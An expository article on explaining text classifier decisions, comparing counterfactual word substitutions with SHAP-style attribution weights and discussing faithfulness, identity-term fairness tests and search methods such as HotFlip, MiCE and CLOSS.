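# Counterfactual word substitutions and SHAP weights as explanations of text classifiers

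## What does it mean to explain a text classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn their rules from examples that people have labelled. Nobody writes these rules down, so the people who run a classifier often cannot tell why it gave a text a particular label.

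Researchers have two main techniques for explaining a text classifier's decision. One is to change a word in the text and record how the classifier's output changes, if at all. The other is to give each word a number for its share in the output, and SHAP is the best-known method of this kind. The two techniques can give different answers for the same classifier and sentence.

### From words to a decision

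A classifier first cuts the text into units and turns them into numbers. In simple systems, the units are whole words. Language models use tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* course slides describe byte-pair encoding, a common way of choosing tokens. It starts from single characters and keeps joining the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A common word therefore tends to become one token, while a rare surname tends to be split into several.

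The textbook example of a learned classifier is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain with film reviews. Each feature of the text, such as the number of positive words in it, has a weight. The classifier multiplies every feature x by its weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

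p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so z is called the log-odds, or logit. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, a short review contains three positive words, two negative words and a "no". Each positive word adds 2.5 to the log-odds, and each negative word subtracts 5. With the remaining features included, the log-odds are 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

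The classifier computes a score, which is a probability or its log-odds, and compares it with a threshold to choose a label. That label is its decision. Jurafsky and Martin's classifier chooses "positive" when the probability exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when the log-odds exceed 0. An edit to the text can change the score a lot without changing the decision, but when the score is close to the threshold, a very small change is enough to flip the decision.

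A language model can also classify text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) turned the 2019 language model GPT-2 into a classifier of film reviews by giving it a prompt with two options, "A" for negative and "B" for positive. They computed probabilities from the model's logits for these two tokens alone. With only two options, the difference between the logits is the log-odds of one label against the other, so the distinction between score and decision applies here in the same way.

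Commercial services often return both a score and a yes-or-no decision. The guide to OpenAI's *Moderation* service, which detects harmful text and images, describes an output with a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm. In the sample output for a frame from a war film, violence has a score of 0.86 and a flag of "true", while graphic violence has a score of 0.38 and a flag of "false". Someone who saw only the flags would not know that the graphic violence score was far from zero.

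Neither number shows which part of the input was responsible, and sometimes that matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) warns that its moderation models may be biased with respect to demographic attributes, because such bias is common in training data. Suppose the service flags a sentence that insults a member of some group. The flag may come from the insult or from the mere mention of the group, and the score does not show which.

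### Two kinds of local explanation

A local explanation explains a classifier's output for one text, while a global explanation describes the classifier as a whole. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks, sorts local explanations by what they communicate. One group consists of ed -based explanations, which give a change to the text and the resulting change in the output. Another consists of attributions, which assign each word in the unchanged text a number, its attribution weight, for its contribution to the score.

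In one of the survey's examples, a classifier gives the sentence "we never feel anything for these characters" a 0.95 probability of being negative. An edit might replace "never" with "always" to test whether the classifier still predicts "negative". An attribution might give "never" a large weight and "these" a weight near zero. SHAP weights are attributions that estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A word's Shapley value averages its contribution over all subsets of the other words.

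Attribution weights explain the score of a single class, so the user has to choose a class first. They can also explain wrong decisions. The survey's third example, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", is a negative comment, but the classifier gives it only a 0.18 probability of being negative. To find out where the mistake came from, a user can compute the weights for the "positive" score.

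### Where counterfactual explanations come from

A counterfactual is an edited version of a text that someone gives to the classifier, and a counterfactual explanation is a small edit that flips the decision. For text, the idea goes back to Martens and Provost's 2011 working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, published in a journal in 2014 as *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. Their case came from online advertising, where advertisers did not want their brands next to pornography or hate speech. Classifiers blocked such pages, and staff had to tell customers why a page counted as objectionable.

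Methods for explaining single decisions already existed, and they produced one number per variable. Martens and Provost thought this format unsuitable for documents. A web page could yield a list with thousands of non-zero entries, and even a reader who looked only at the top of the list would not know which combination of words had led to the decision. They proposed a set of words instead. Let D be a document that the classifier C puts in class c. An explanation is a set E of words from D such that

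C(D without E) ≠ c, and C(D without E′) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E.

Removing all the words in E changes the class, but removing only some of them does not. For one page, the set had six words: "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. The sets typically had about a dozen words.

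Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, defined counterfactual explanations in general terms. In such an explanation, a system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which Wachter and colleagues describe with a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world". The paper is about automated decisions on people, such as loans, and what European data-protection law should require of them. In its example, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns something they can act on or dispute without having to understand how the system works.

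They named Martens and Provost's method as the most similar method in machine learning and pointed out its main restriction: it only removes words. It cannot easily add a word or change a quantity such as income. Replacing a word means removing one and adding another, so word substitution needs the wider definition.

A counterfactual explanation is deliberately incomplete. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and computed what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The changes included race for black students but not for white students, although the network was the same. A counterfactual that includes race shows that the prediction depended on it, but one that omits race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, if an edit flips a text classifier's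 decision without changing the word "moving", that word may still have mattered.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Software usually displays attribution weights by highlighting the text, with stronger colour for larger weights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that judging such a display by eye confuses two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A word-based explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what the classifier responds to.

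Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers asked people which words they would base their own decision on, and presented the answers as an explanation of the model, the result would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

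The second case is realistic. A reader accepts a highlight on "dull" in a film review because that word would have decided the reader's own judgment, but the classifier may have learned something else. Eshuijs and colleagues built a classifier of this kind by planting the names of two actors in about 0.3% of the training reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. The classifier got 84% of positive test reviews right with the original actors' names in place, but only 54% when the researchers swapped in the actor from the negative reviews. For negative reviews and the other actor, accuracy fell from 70% to 33%. When a name caused a positive review to be classified as negative, an explanation that highlighted some mildly critical phrase would be false, but it would persuade most readers.

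A correct explanation can also look absurd. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained logistic regression classifiers on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half invented by crowd workers. The classifiers did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, at best 1) of 0.88, and "Chicago" was among the words that consistently counted towards "deceptive". The researchers read this off the classifiers' coefficients, so there is little doubt that the word carried weight. They explain that people who invent a review tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city. They also cite earlier work in which "problems" counted towards positive sentiment, which makes sense given phrases like "no problems". Lyu and colleagues conclude more generally that when an explanation looks odd, either the model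 does not reason as people do or the explanation misdescribes it, and one cannot tell which by inspection alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot be used to test faithfulness either, because a method should be able to explain wrong decisions too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, also separates faithfulness from correctness, since a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there.

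Better performance by users is little evidence that an explanation is faithful. In an artificial example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the classifier at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlights would be unrelated to anything the classifier had computed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful the worst combination, for instance when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

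Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere. An explanation is simpler than the model, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a single counterexample does little to show whether the method is good enough for a given use. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or even for a particular group of similar texts.

There is still no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the proxies for the ground truth that earlier evaluations had used, including human reasoning and changes in predicted probability, and notes that they led to conflicting recommendations. Its solution was to plant shortcuts in the training data, so that the experimenters knew in advance which words an explanation should highlight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral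 thesis, uses the same definitions of faithfulness and plausibility and still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### A toy classifier

The problem disappears when the classifier is simple enough for anyone to read its rule. Take one that labels short comments on films and computes the log-odds of "positive" as follows:

log-odds = −1 + min(2, 2 × great + 2 × moving) − 3 × bad

Here "great" is 1 if the word "great" occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, and "moving" works the same way. "Bad" is 1 if "terrible" or "flop" occurs and 0 otherwise. No other word has any effect. The function min takes the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets, so "great" and "moving" together add at most 2. The decision is "positive" when the log-odds are above 0.

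For the sentence "A great, moving film", the score is −1 + 2 = 1. This corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and the decision is positive.

"Great" and "moving" are redundant in this sentence because either one alone gives the full score. In logistic regression on single words, each word adds its own weight to the log-odds regardless of the other words, so this redundancy doesn't arise. The toy classifier therefore violates the assumption that contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption among those behind highlighted-text explanations and note that it has been justifiably criticized.

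## What does changing one word show?

Unlike the toy classifier, a neural network has no short rule to read, but anyone who can run it can change a word and compare the outputs. This doesn't require access to the network's weights or training data, so it also works on a commercial service that returns only a score or a label.

### The procedure

1. Choose a position in the text.
2. Choose one or more replacements for the word at that position.
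3. Run the classifier on each edited text, leaving every other word as it was.
4. Record the new score and the new decision, and compare them with the originals.

Write f(x) for the score of text x, and x[i→w] for the same text with word i replaced by w. The substitution effect is

effect(i, w) = f(x) − f(x[i→w])

A positive effect means the score was higher with the original word than with w. Both scores are actual outputs of the classifier, so the effect doesn't rely on an estimate or a model of it.

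Language models used as classifiers can label the same text differently from one run to the next, which complicates these tests. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments twice, and 2.4% of its toxicity flags changed. When they tested edits, they had the model label each edited comment in the same batch as its original.

### Four edits to the toy sentence

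The original sentence, "A great, moving film", has log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73 and a positive decision.

| Edit | New log-odds | New probability | Substitution effect (log-odds) | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great → long | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | no |
| great → terrible | −2 | 0.12 | 3 | yes |
| film → movie | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | no |
| film → flop | −2 | 0.12 | 3 | yes |

Changing "great" to "terrible" flips the decision, so the edit is a valid counterfactual explanation, but it does not show that "great" was responsible for the positive decision. The whole effect of 3 comes from adding "terrible". Changing "great" to "long" leaves the score unchanged, because "moving" alone supplies the full 2 points. Substitution effects at one position add up, so the effect of changing "great" to "terrible" is the sum of the effects of changing "great" to "long" (0) and "long" to "terrible" (3). An intermediate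 word can therefore separate the effect of removing the original word from the effect of adding the new one, although the split depends on which intermediate word is chosen.

Changing "film" to "flop" shows this more clearly, because the classifier's rule doesn't use "film", but replacing it still flips the decision. The flip is good evidence that the classifier responds to "flop", but it is no evidence that "film" supported the positive decision.

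Edits that leave the score unchanged are also evidence. If this sentence owed its positive label to "great", then "A long, moving film" should score lower, but it doesn't. This result holds only for this sentence. In "A great film", replacing "great" with "long" lowers the log-odds from 1 to −1 and flips the decision. Swapping "film" and "movie" also changes nothing, but this shows only that the classifier treats the two words alike here, which would be equally true if each of them added a point to the score.

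In *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on film reviews and searched for small edits that flipped its decisions. "This film is great and great" became negative when one "great" changed to "terrible". As with the toy sentence, this flip alone cannot show whether the lost praise or the new criticism mattered. "The film is awful" became positive when "awful" changed to "truly". "Truly" is not praise, so losing "awful" was probably enough to flip the decision, unless the network had learned to associate "truly" with good reviews.

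### Choosing the replacement

Since a substitution effect belongs to a pair of words, the choice of replacement determines what the test measures.

Deleting the word shows how the classifier's output changes without it, but it also shortens the text and often makes it ungrammatical. Replacing the word with a mask token, such as the placeholder for padding or for an unknown word, keeps the length but adds something a reader would never see in a normal sentence. With either method, part of the change in output may come from the odd input rather than from the loss of the word.

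Substituting a neutral word keeps the sentence ordinary, but assumes that the word is also neutral to the classifier. "Long" has no effect in the toy classifier, but a network trained on real reviews may count it as negative. An antonym usually produces a larger effect and is more likely to cause a flip, but that effect combines removing the original word with adding its opposite. The remaining option is to sample words from a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from their context. Its suggestions tend to fit the sentence, but they can include synonyms, antonyms and the original word itself, so a single sample is little evidence of the original word's effect.

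The choice of edit can change the measured effect considerably. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) edited 200 harmless comments that mentioned Islam. They made two versions of each, one with the relevant words deleted and one that used a word list to swap them for Christian equivalents. They judged 46.6% of the deletions and 96.5% of the swaps fluent, then ran the acceptable edits through Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service. Deletions lowered the toxicity score by 0.17 on average, and swaps lowered it by 0.08. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats references to any religion as somewhat toxic, and a swap leaves such a reference in place. Because far fewer deletions were acceptable, the two averages cover different sets of comments, which may explain some of the gap.

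### Averaging over likely replacements

One way to avoid depending on a single replacement is to try many and average the results. The aim is to compare f(x) with the score of the text without word i. Most classifiers cannot score a sentence with a gap as such, so that second score has no definite value. It is possible, however, to compute the score one would expect if the gap were filled in the usual way. Let p(w | rest) be the probability of word w at that position, given the other words. Then

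f(x without i) = Σ p(w | rest) × f(x[i→w])

where the sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. Now subtract this from f(x). The probabilities add up to 1, so f(x) can move inside the sum:

averaged effect = Σ p(w | rest) × [f(x) − f(x[i→w])]

The result is the mean of the individual substitution effects, weighted by how likely each replacement is in context.

Suppose a language model fills the gap in "A ___, moving film" with "terrible" 10% of the time, and otherwise with words such as "great", "long" and "beautiful", which leave the score at 1. The averaged effect of "great" is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3 in log-odds. "Great" receives a positive weight because the word could have been "terrible", even though the sentence would score the same without it.

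Two methods from 2020 use this average. Both take the replacement probabilities from BERT, a masked language model from Google. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, subtract probabilities. If P(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class of interest, the weight of word i is

P(x) − Σ p(w | rest) × P(x[i→w])

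This lies between −1 and 1. They estimate the sum by drawing 100 replacements for each word.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the probabilities in the same way but convert to log-odds before subtracting:

log₂ odds(P(x)) − log₂ odds(Σ p(w | rest) × P(x[i→w]))

The method runs the classifier on every candidate word whose likelihood exceeds 0.00001, instead of sampling candidates. This took an average of 791 runs per word, compared with 30,522 for BERT's full vocabulary. The resulting weights had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the sum over the full vocabulary.

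In the toy case, the average probability is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.670. Harbecke and Alt's formula gives "great" a weight of 0.06, and Kim and colleagues' formula gives 0.42. Both weights depend on the same average and fall as it rises, so given the same replacement probabilities, the two formulas always rank the words of a sentence in the same order.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier gave a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the comma before "great" with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, as if the comma had supported the decision. When "a" replaced the comma, the probability was 0.977. With "not", it fell to 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement contributed little to the average.

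Harbecke and Alt's classifier correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. When they replaced "forced" with "cold", the probability of "negative" stayed near 1, but with "warm" or "beautiful" it fell below 0.001. Their averaging method gave "forced" a high weight, while deletion did not. Much of that weight must therefore come from what words like "warm" add to the sentence, as with "terrible" in the toy example. Across whole test sets, the correlation between the two methods' weights was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. These correlations measure how closely the methods agree, not which one is more faithful.

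Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-weighted words one by one with BERT's suggestions and tracked how fast the classifier's probability fell. The average area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for their method and 0.528 for padding tokens. They also reported smaller weights on words that people tagged as neutral, 0.053 on average against 0.175. That comparison is closer to a test of plausibility, because a classifier may well respond to words that people consider neutral.

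*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced input marginalization's advantage over deletion but argued that it came from the test, since both the method and the test used BERT to replace words. When the test deleted words instead, deletion did better, scoring 0.424 against 0.473 for input marginalization (lower is better). The paper also compared the methods on four measures that avoid this bias and found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

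Another problem is that Harbecke and Alt's formula limits the weight of predictable words. The original word is one of the candidates, and replacing it with itself has no effect. If the language model gives the original word a probability of q, its weight can be at most 1 − q in size. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 in "it is a good stepping stone", so the weight cannot exceed 0.021, however strongly the classifier responds to the word. In Pham and colleagues' tests of input marginalization, the weights of such words stayed near zero even when the classifier's parameters were randomised.

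Whether this is a fault depends on how the number is used. Harbecke and Alt interpret it as the value of the information that a word adds, and a word that is easy to predict from its context adds almost none. However, a value near zero doesn't show whether the classifier responds to "stepping", and the individual effects behind the average are more useful for that. The average also depends on a second model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the weight of "movie" in one example fell from 0.631 to 0.321 and that of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier was unchanged.

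### Probability or log-odds

Which of two substitutions has the larger effect can depend on whether the score is a log-odds or a probability. In the toy classifier, changing "A great film" to "A long film" lowers the log-odds from 1 to −1 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Changing "A film" to "A flop" lowers the log-odds more, from −1 to −4, but the probability less, from 0.27 to 0.02.

| Edit | Effect in log-odds | Effect in probability | Flip |
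|---|---|---|---|
| A great film → A long film | 2 | 0.46 | yes |
| A film → A flop | 3 | 0.25 | no |

"Flop" has the larger effect in log-odds but the smaller effect in probability, because the sigmoid function is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1. A small step in log-odds changes the probability by about P(1 − P) times that step, which is a quarter of the step at P = 0.5 and about a twentieth at P = 0.95.

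Edited versions of a text rank in the same order by log-odds as by probability, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. But when two edits move the score in opposite directions, which one has the larger effect can depend on the scale. If the original text has log-odds of 3, an edit that raises them to 6 has a larger effect in log-odds than one that lowers them to 1, but the first raises the probability by only 0.04, while the second lowers it by 0.22. A ranking of "the most influential words" that ignores the sign of each effect can therefore change with the scale.

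### Swapping identity terms

Researchers have used one-word swaps to check whether toxicity classifiers treat social groups alike. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The score was 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". Only one word differs between these sentences, so that word must account for the different scores.

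Garg and colleagues summarised many such swaps by averaging the absolute difference |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps for each text, and then over all texts. This average gap was 0.14 for short non-toxic comments from an internet forum. They tried three ways to reduce it. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder reduced it to 0 by design. Adding swapped copies of comments to the training data reduced it only to 0.127. Penalising differences between the log-odds of swapped pairs during training reduced it to as little as 0.002.

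A classifier can have a small gap and still give wrong scores. With the placeholder, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, which overestimates the toxicity of both. The improvement was also largely limited to the words used in training. On 12 identity terms held out of training, the gap was 0.091 for the original network, 0.090 with the placeholder and 0.076 with the strongest penalty.

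A substitution effect shows that the classifier distinguishes two words, but people have to decide whether it should, because not every effect is a fault. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the original network had caught and the network with the strongest penalty had missed. In 27 of them, one of the authors judged that the identity term mattered to the toxicity. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on the same measure, with training on swapped examples making scores more equal across groups for non-toxic phrases but less equal for toxic ones.

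Averages can also understate how much a substitution changes the score of an individual comment. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced a pronoun in real online comments with the names of controversial public figures. On Reddit comments, each name's average effect on the toxicity score ranged from a fall of almost 0.02 to a rise of just over 0.03, but the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names within a single comment averaged more than 0.10. They estimate that a different name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic, depending on the threshold. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) therefore keeps the individual effects, describing each term by 33 toxicity scores, one for each template sentence in which the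 term replaces "person".

Swaps of this kind can still change the decisions of recent language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detectors, and filled in each template with seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. Even so, changing only the group flipped the decision in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful but not the same sentence about women. Across the hateful templates, its miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other groups.

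The swaps also showed that a comparison of raw error rates was misleading, because it mixed the effect of the group with the effect of the other words. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of the wrongly flagged sentences contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups and not for others. On identical templates, GLM's excess for Black people was only 3.6 points.

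Yue and Vance applied the same logic to "you", a word that names no group. Among news comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more. Comments that address someone may also contain more questions or disagreement, so these figures do not show that the pronoun is responsible. Yue and Vance therefore changed "you" and its related forms to the matching forms of "they". This lowered the flag rate by 4.8 percentage points for non-toxic comments with one such word and by 13.0 points for those with three. The pronoun affects the decision, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

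They also ran the test in the other direction. In clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, removing "you" lowered the flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in similar replies without a "you" raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. The increase was smaller than the decrease, although both groups of replies were about equally deep in their threads. Yue and Vance point out that an original "you" deep in a thread usually addresses the person being answered, so the word's effect depends on the comment around it.

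## How are edits found when no single word flips the decision?

In "A great, moving film", "great" and "moving" are redundant, so no single removal flips the toy classifier's decision. Removing both lowers the log-odds to −1 and makes the decision negative. Anyone who tests the words one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Finding such combinations is a search problem. Let C(x) be the decision for text x, and d(x, x′) the distance between x and an edited version x′, such as the number of words that differ. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the problem for a chosen new label y′ as

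minimise d(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = y′

Trying every edit is rarely possible. A 20-token sentence has more than a million subsets of tokens to delete, and replacing any two of its tokens with others from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 gives about 177 billion combinations. Practical methods therefore test only some edits and may miss the smallest one that flips the decision.

The result also depends on whether the search can replace words or only remove them. If it can replace them, changing "film" to "flop" is enough to flip the decision, but that edit does not show which words supported the positive decision. A search that can only remove words has to remove both "great" and "moving".

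### Irreducible sets of words

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe the word sets that Martens and Provost looked for as causal, because removing the whole set changes the decision, and irreducible, because removing only part of it does not. They also extend the definition beyond deletion by changing each feature in the set to a value chosen in advance, such as the average income in a credit decision. For text, that value could be a gap or a neutral word.

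Irreducible does not mean smallest. A text can have one irreducible set of two words and another of six, with no word in common.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' search generalises Martens and Provost's. It is a best-first search, which means that it always continues from the most promising set found so far:

1. Start a queue that contains only the empty set, with the score of the original text.
2. Take from the queue the set with the lowest score for the original class, and run the classifier with that set's words removed.
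3. If the decision is unchanged, add each remaining word to the set in turn, compute the scores of these larger sets and put them in the queue. Leave out any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. If the decision has changed, test every subset, and record the smallest one that also changes the decision.
5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty or the search reaches its limit, which is 30 rounds by default.

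On the toy sentence, with ties broken by word order, the search runs as follows.

| Round | Words removed | Log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | positive |
| 2 | A | 1 | positive |
| 3 | great | 1 | positive |
| 4 | great, moving | −1 | negative |

In round 3, the search pairs "great" with each of the other words. Removing "great" and "moving" gives a score of −1, so the search takes this pair next. Removing either word alone doesn't flip the decision, so the pair is irreducible. It is also the only explanation, since any removal that keeps one of the two words leaves the score at 1.

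Testing subsets in step 4 matters because the words that lower the score most need not be the ones that decide the label. In one of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, three features are all present and the system decides "yes" when the score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The score starts at 22. Removing A₃ lowers it to 2, while removing A₁ or A₂ alone lowers it only to 11, so the search begins with A₃. It then adds A₁ to the removed words, which lowers the score to 1, and A₂, which lowers it to 0 and flips the decision. Testing the subsets shows that removing A₁ and A₂ is enough, so the search drops A₃. Such tests require a lot of computation for larger sets. A set of 12 words, about the typical size for Martens and Provost's web pages, has 4,096 subsets.

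Redundant words are harder for this search to handle in long texts than in the toy sentence. All four single-word removals in the toy sentence gave the same score, so the search could not use the scores to rank "great" ahead of "A". In a 200-word review, it could use up its 30 rounds on irrelevant words. But neural networks seldom produce exact ties, and removing one of two redundant words may still lower the score slightly, which would move that removal up the queue.

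The shortest explanation is not always the most useful, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a cost to each change. The search then prioritizes sets of changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. In their example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. Assigning an infinite cost to changing his sex directs the search towards habits he could change.

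### Using gradients to choose replacements

A search that replaces words has to choose both the positions and the new words. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built to attack classifiers, estimates the effect of every possible replacement at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each input number changes. Each position in the text has one input number per vocabulary item, equal to 1 for the item that is present and 0 for all others. If J is the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, the estimated effect of replacing a with b at position i is

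change in J ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

One run of the classifier and one gradient computation give this estimate for all positions and replacements. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search. At each step, the search keeps a fixed number of the best partial edits, extends each by one change and recomputes the gradients.

The estimate assumes that the classifier's score changes linearly around the original text. In the toy sentence, the two praise words together would be worth 4 points, which is above the cap of 2, so slightly reducing either has no effect and both gradients are zero. The estimated effect of replacing both with neutral words is therefore zero, but the actual effect is 2 points. Recomputing the gradients after each change reduces this problem, but it doesn't help with choosing the first change.

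HotFlip would not search for that pair anyway, because it estimates that inserting "terrible" has a large effect at any position. The basic method does not favour grammatical text, so "Terrible great, moving film" is as good a solution as "A terrible, moving film".

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly changed single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made their classifier relabel a report about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Because such attacks are supposed to preserve meaning, the researchers required any whole-word replacement to be similar to the original word and to have the same part of speech. With these constraints, one or two swaps could flip only 2% of the correctly classified film-review sentences.

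A counterfactual explanation may change a text's meaning, so it doesn't need the constraints that attack methods use to preserve it. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, removed these constraints from several attack methods. One of them, BAE, then failed to flip the RoBERTa classifier's decision on 16.6% of short film reviews, down from 69.4%. A low flip rate can therefore result from the search's constraints rather than the classifier's stability.

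### Producing natural replacements

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) makes edits more natural by having a language model, T5, write them. Ross et al. first masked the words with the largest gradients and trained T5 to restore them, given the rest of the text and its label. To explain a decision, they masked words in the same way but supplied the opposite label, so T5 filled the gaps with words that suited the new class.

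An edit has to mask enough text to flip the decision without changing more than necessary. To choose how much to mask, MiCE runs a binary search over masking levels from 0% to 55%. It generates 15 versions at each level and keeps the three that bring the classifier closest to the new label. It stops as soon as an edit flips the decision, or after three rounds.

MiCE flipped the classifier's decision on all 5,000 film reviews, changing 17.3% of the words on average. With randomly chosen gaps, it still flipped every decision but changed 25.7% of the words. When Ross and colleagues skipped the editor's training, it flipped 99.5% of the decisions and changed 36.0% of the words. A near-perfect flip rate is therefore easy to reach on film reviews if the edits may be large, so it is of little use for judging a method without a measure of how small the edits are. Multiple-choice questions about a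 passage were harder, and MiCE flipped 91.5% of the answers while changing 33.1% of the words.

Pope and Fern's method, CLOSS, replaces tokens one for one. It obtains 30 candidates for each position from a language model, after first shifting the text's internal representation towards the new label. It then estimates how useful each candidate is in combination with others. Let V(L) be the change in score when a set L of substitutions is made together. The value of a substitution s is

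value(s) = average V(L) over sets with s − average V(L) over sets without s

All the sets have the same size. This is a version of the Shapley value, but it scores a substitution, whereas a SHAP weight scores a word in the original text. CLOSS estimates the averages from a sample of sets, then runs a beam search that tries the substitutions with the highest values first.

The toy sentence shows why testing combinations helps. Four substitutions have no effect alone: "A" to "One", "great" to "long", "moving" to "slow" and "film" to "movie". Of their six possible pairs, only the one that replaces both "great" and "moving" changes the log-odds, by 2. The average change is 2/3 over the three pairs that include "great" to "long" and 0 over the three that don't, so that substitution has a value of 0.67. "Moving" to "slow" has the same value, while the other two substitutions have a value of −0.67.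 Ranking by these values puts the right pair first, although testing single words couldn't distinguish the four substitutions.

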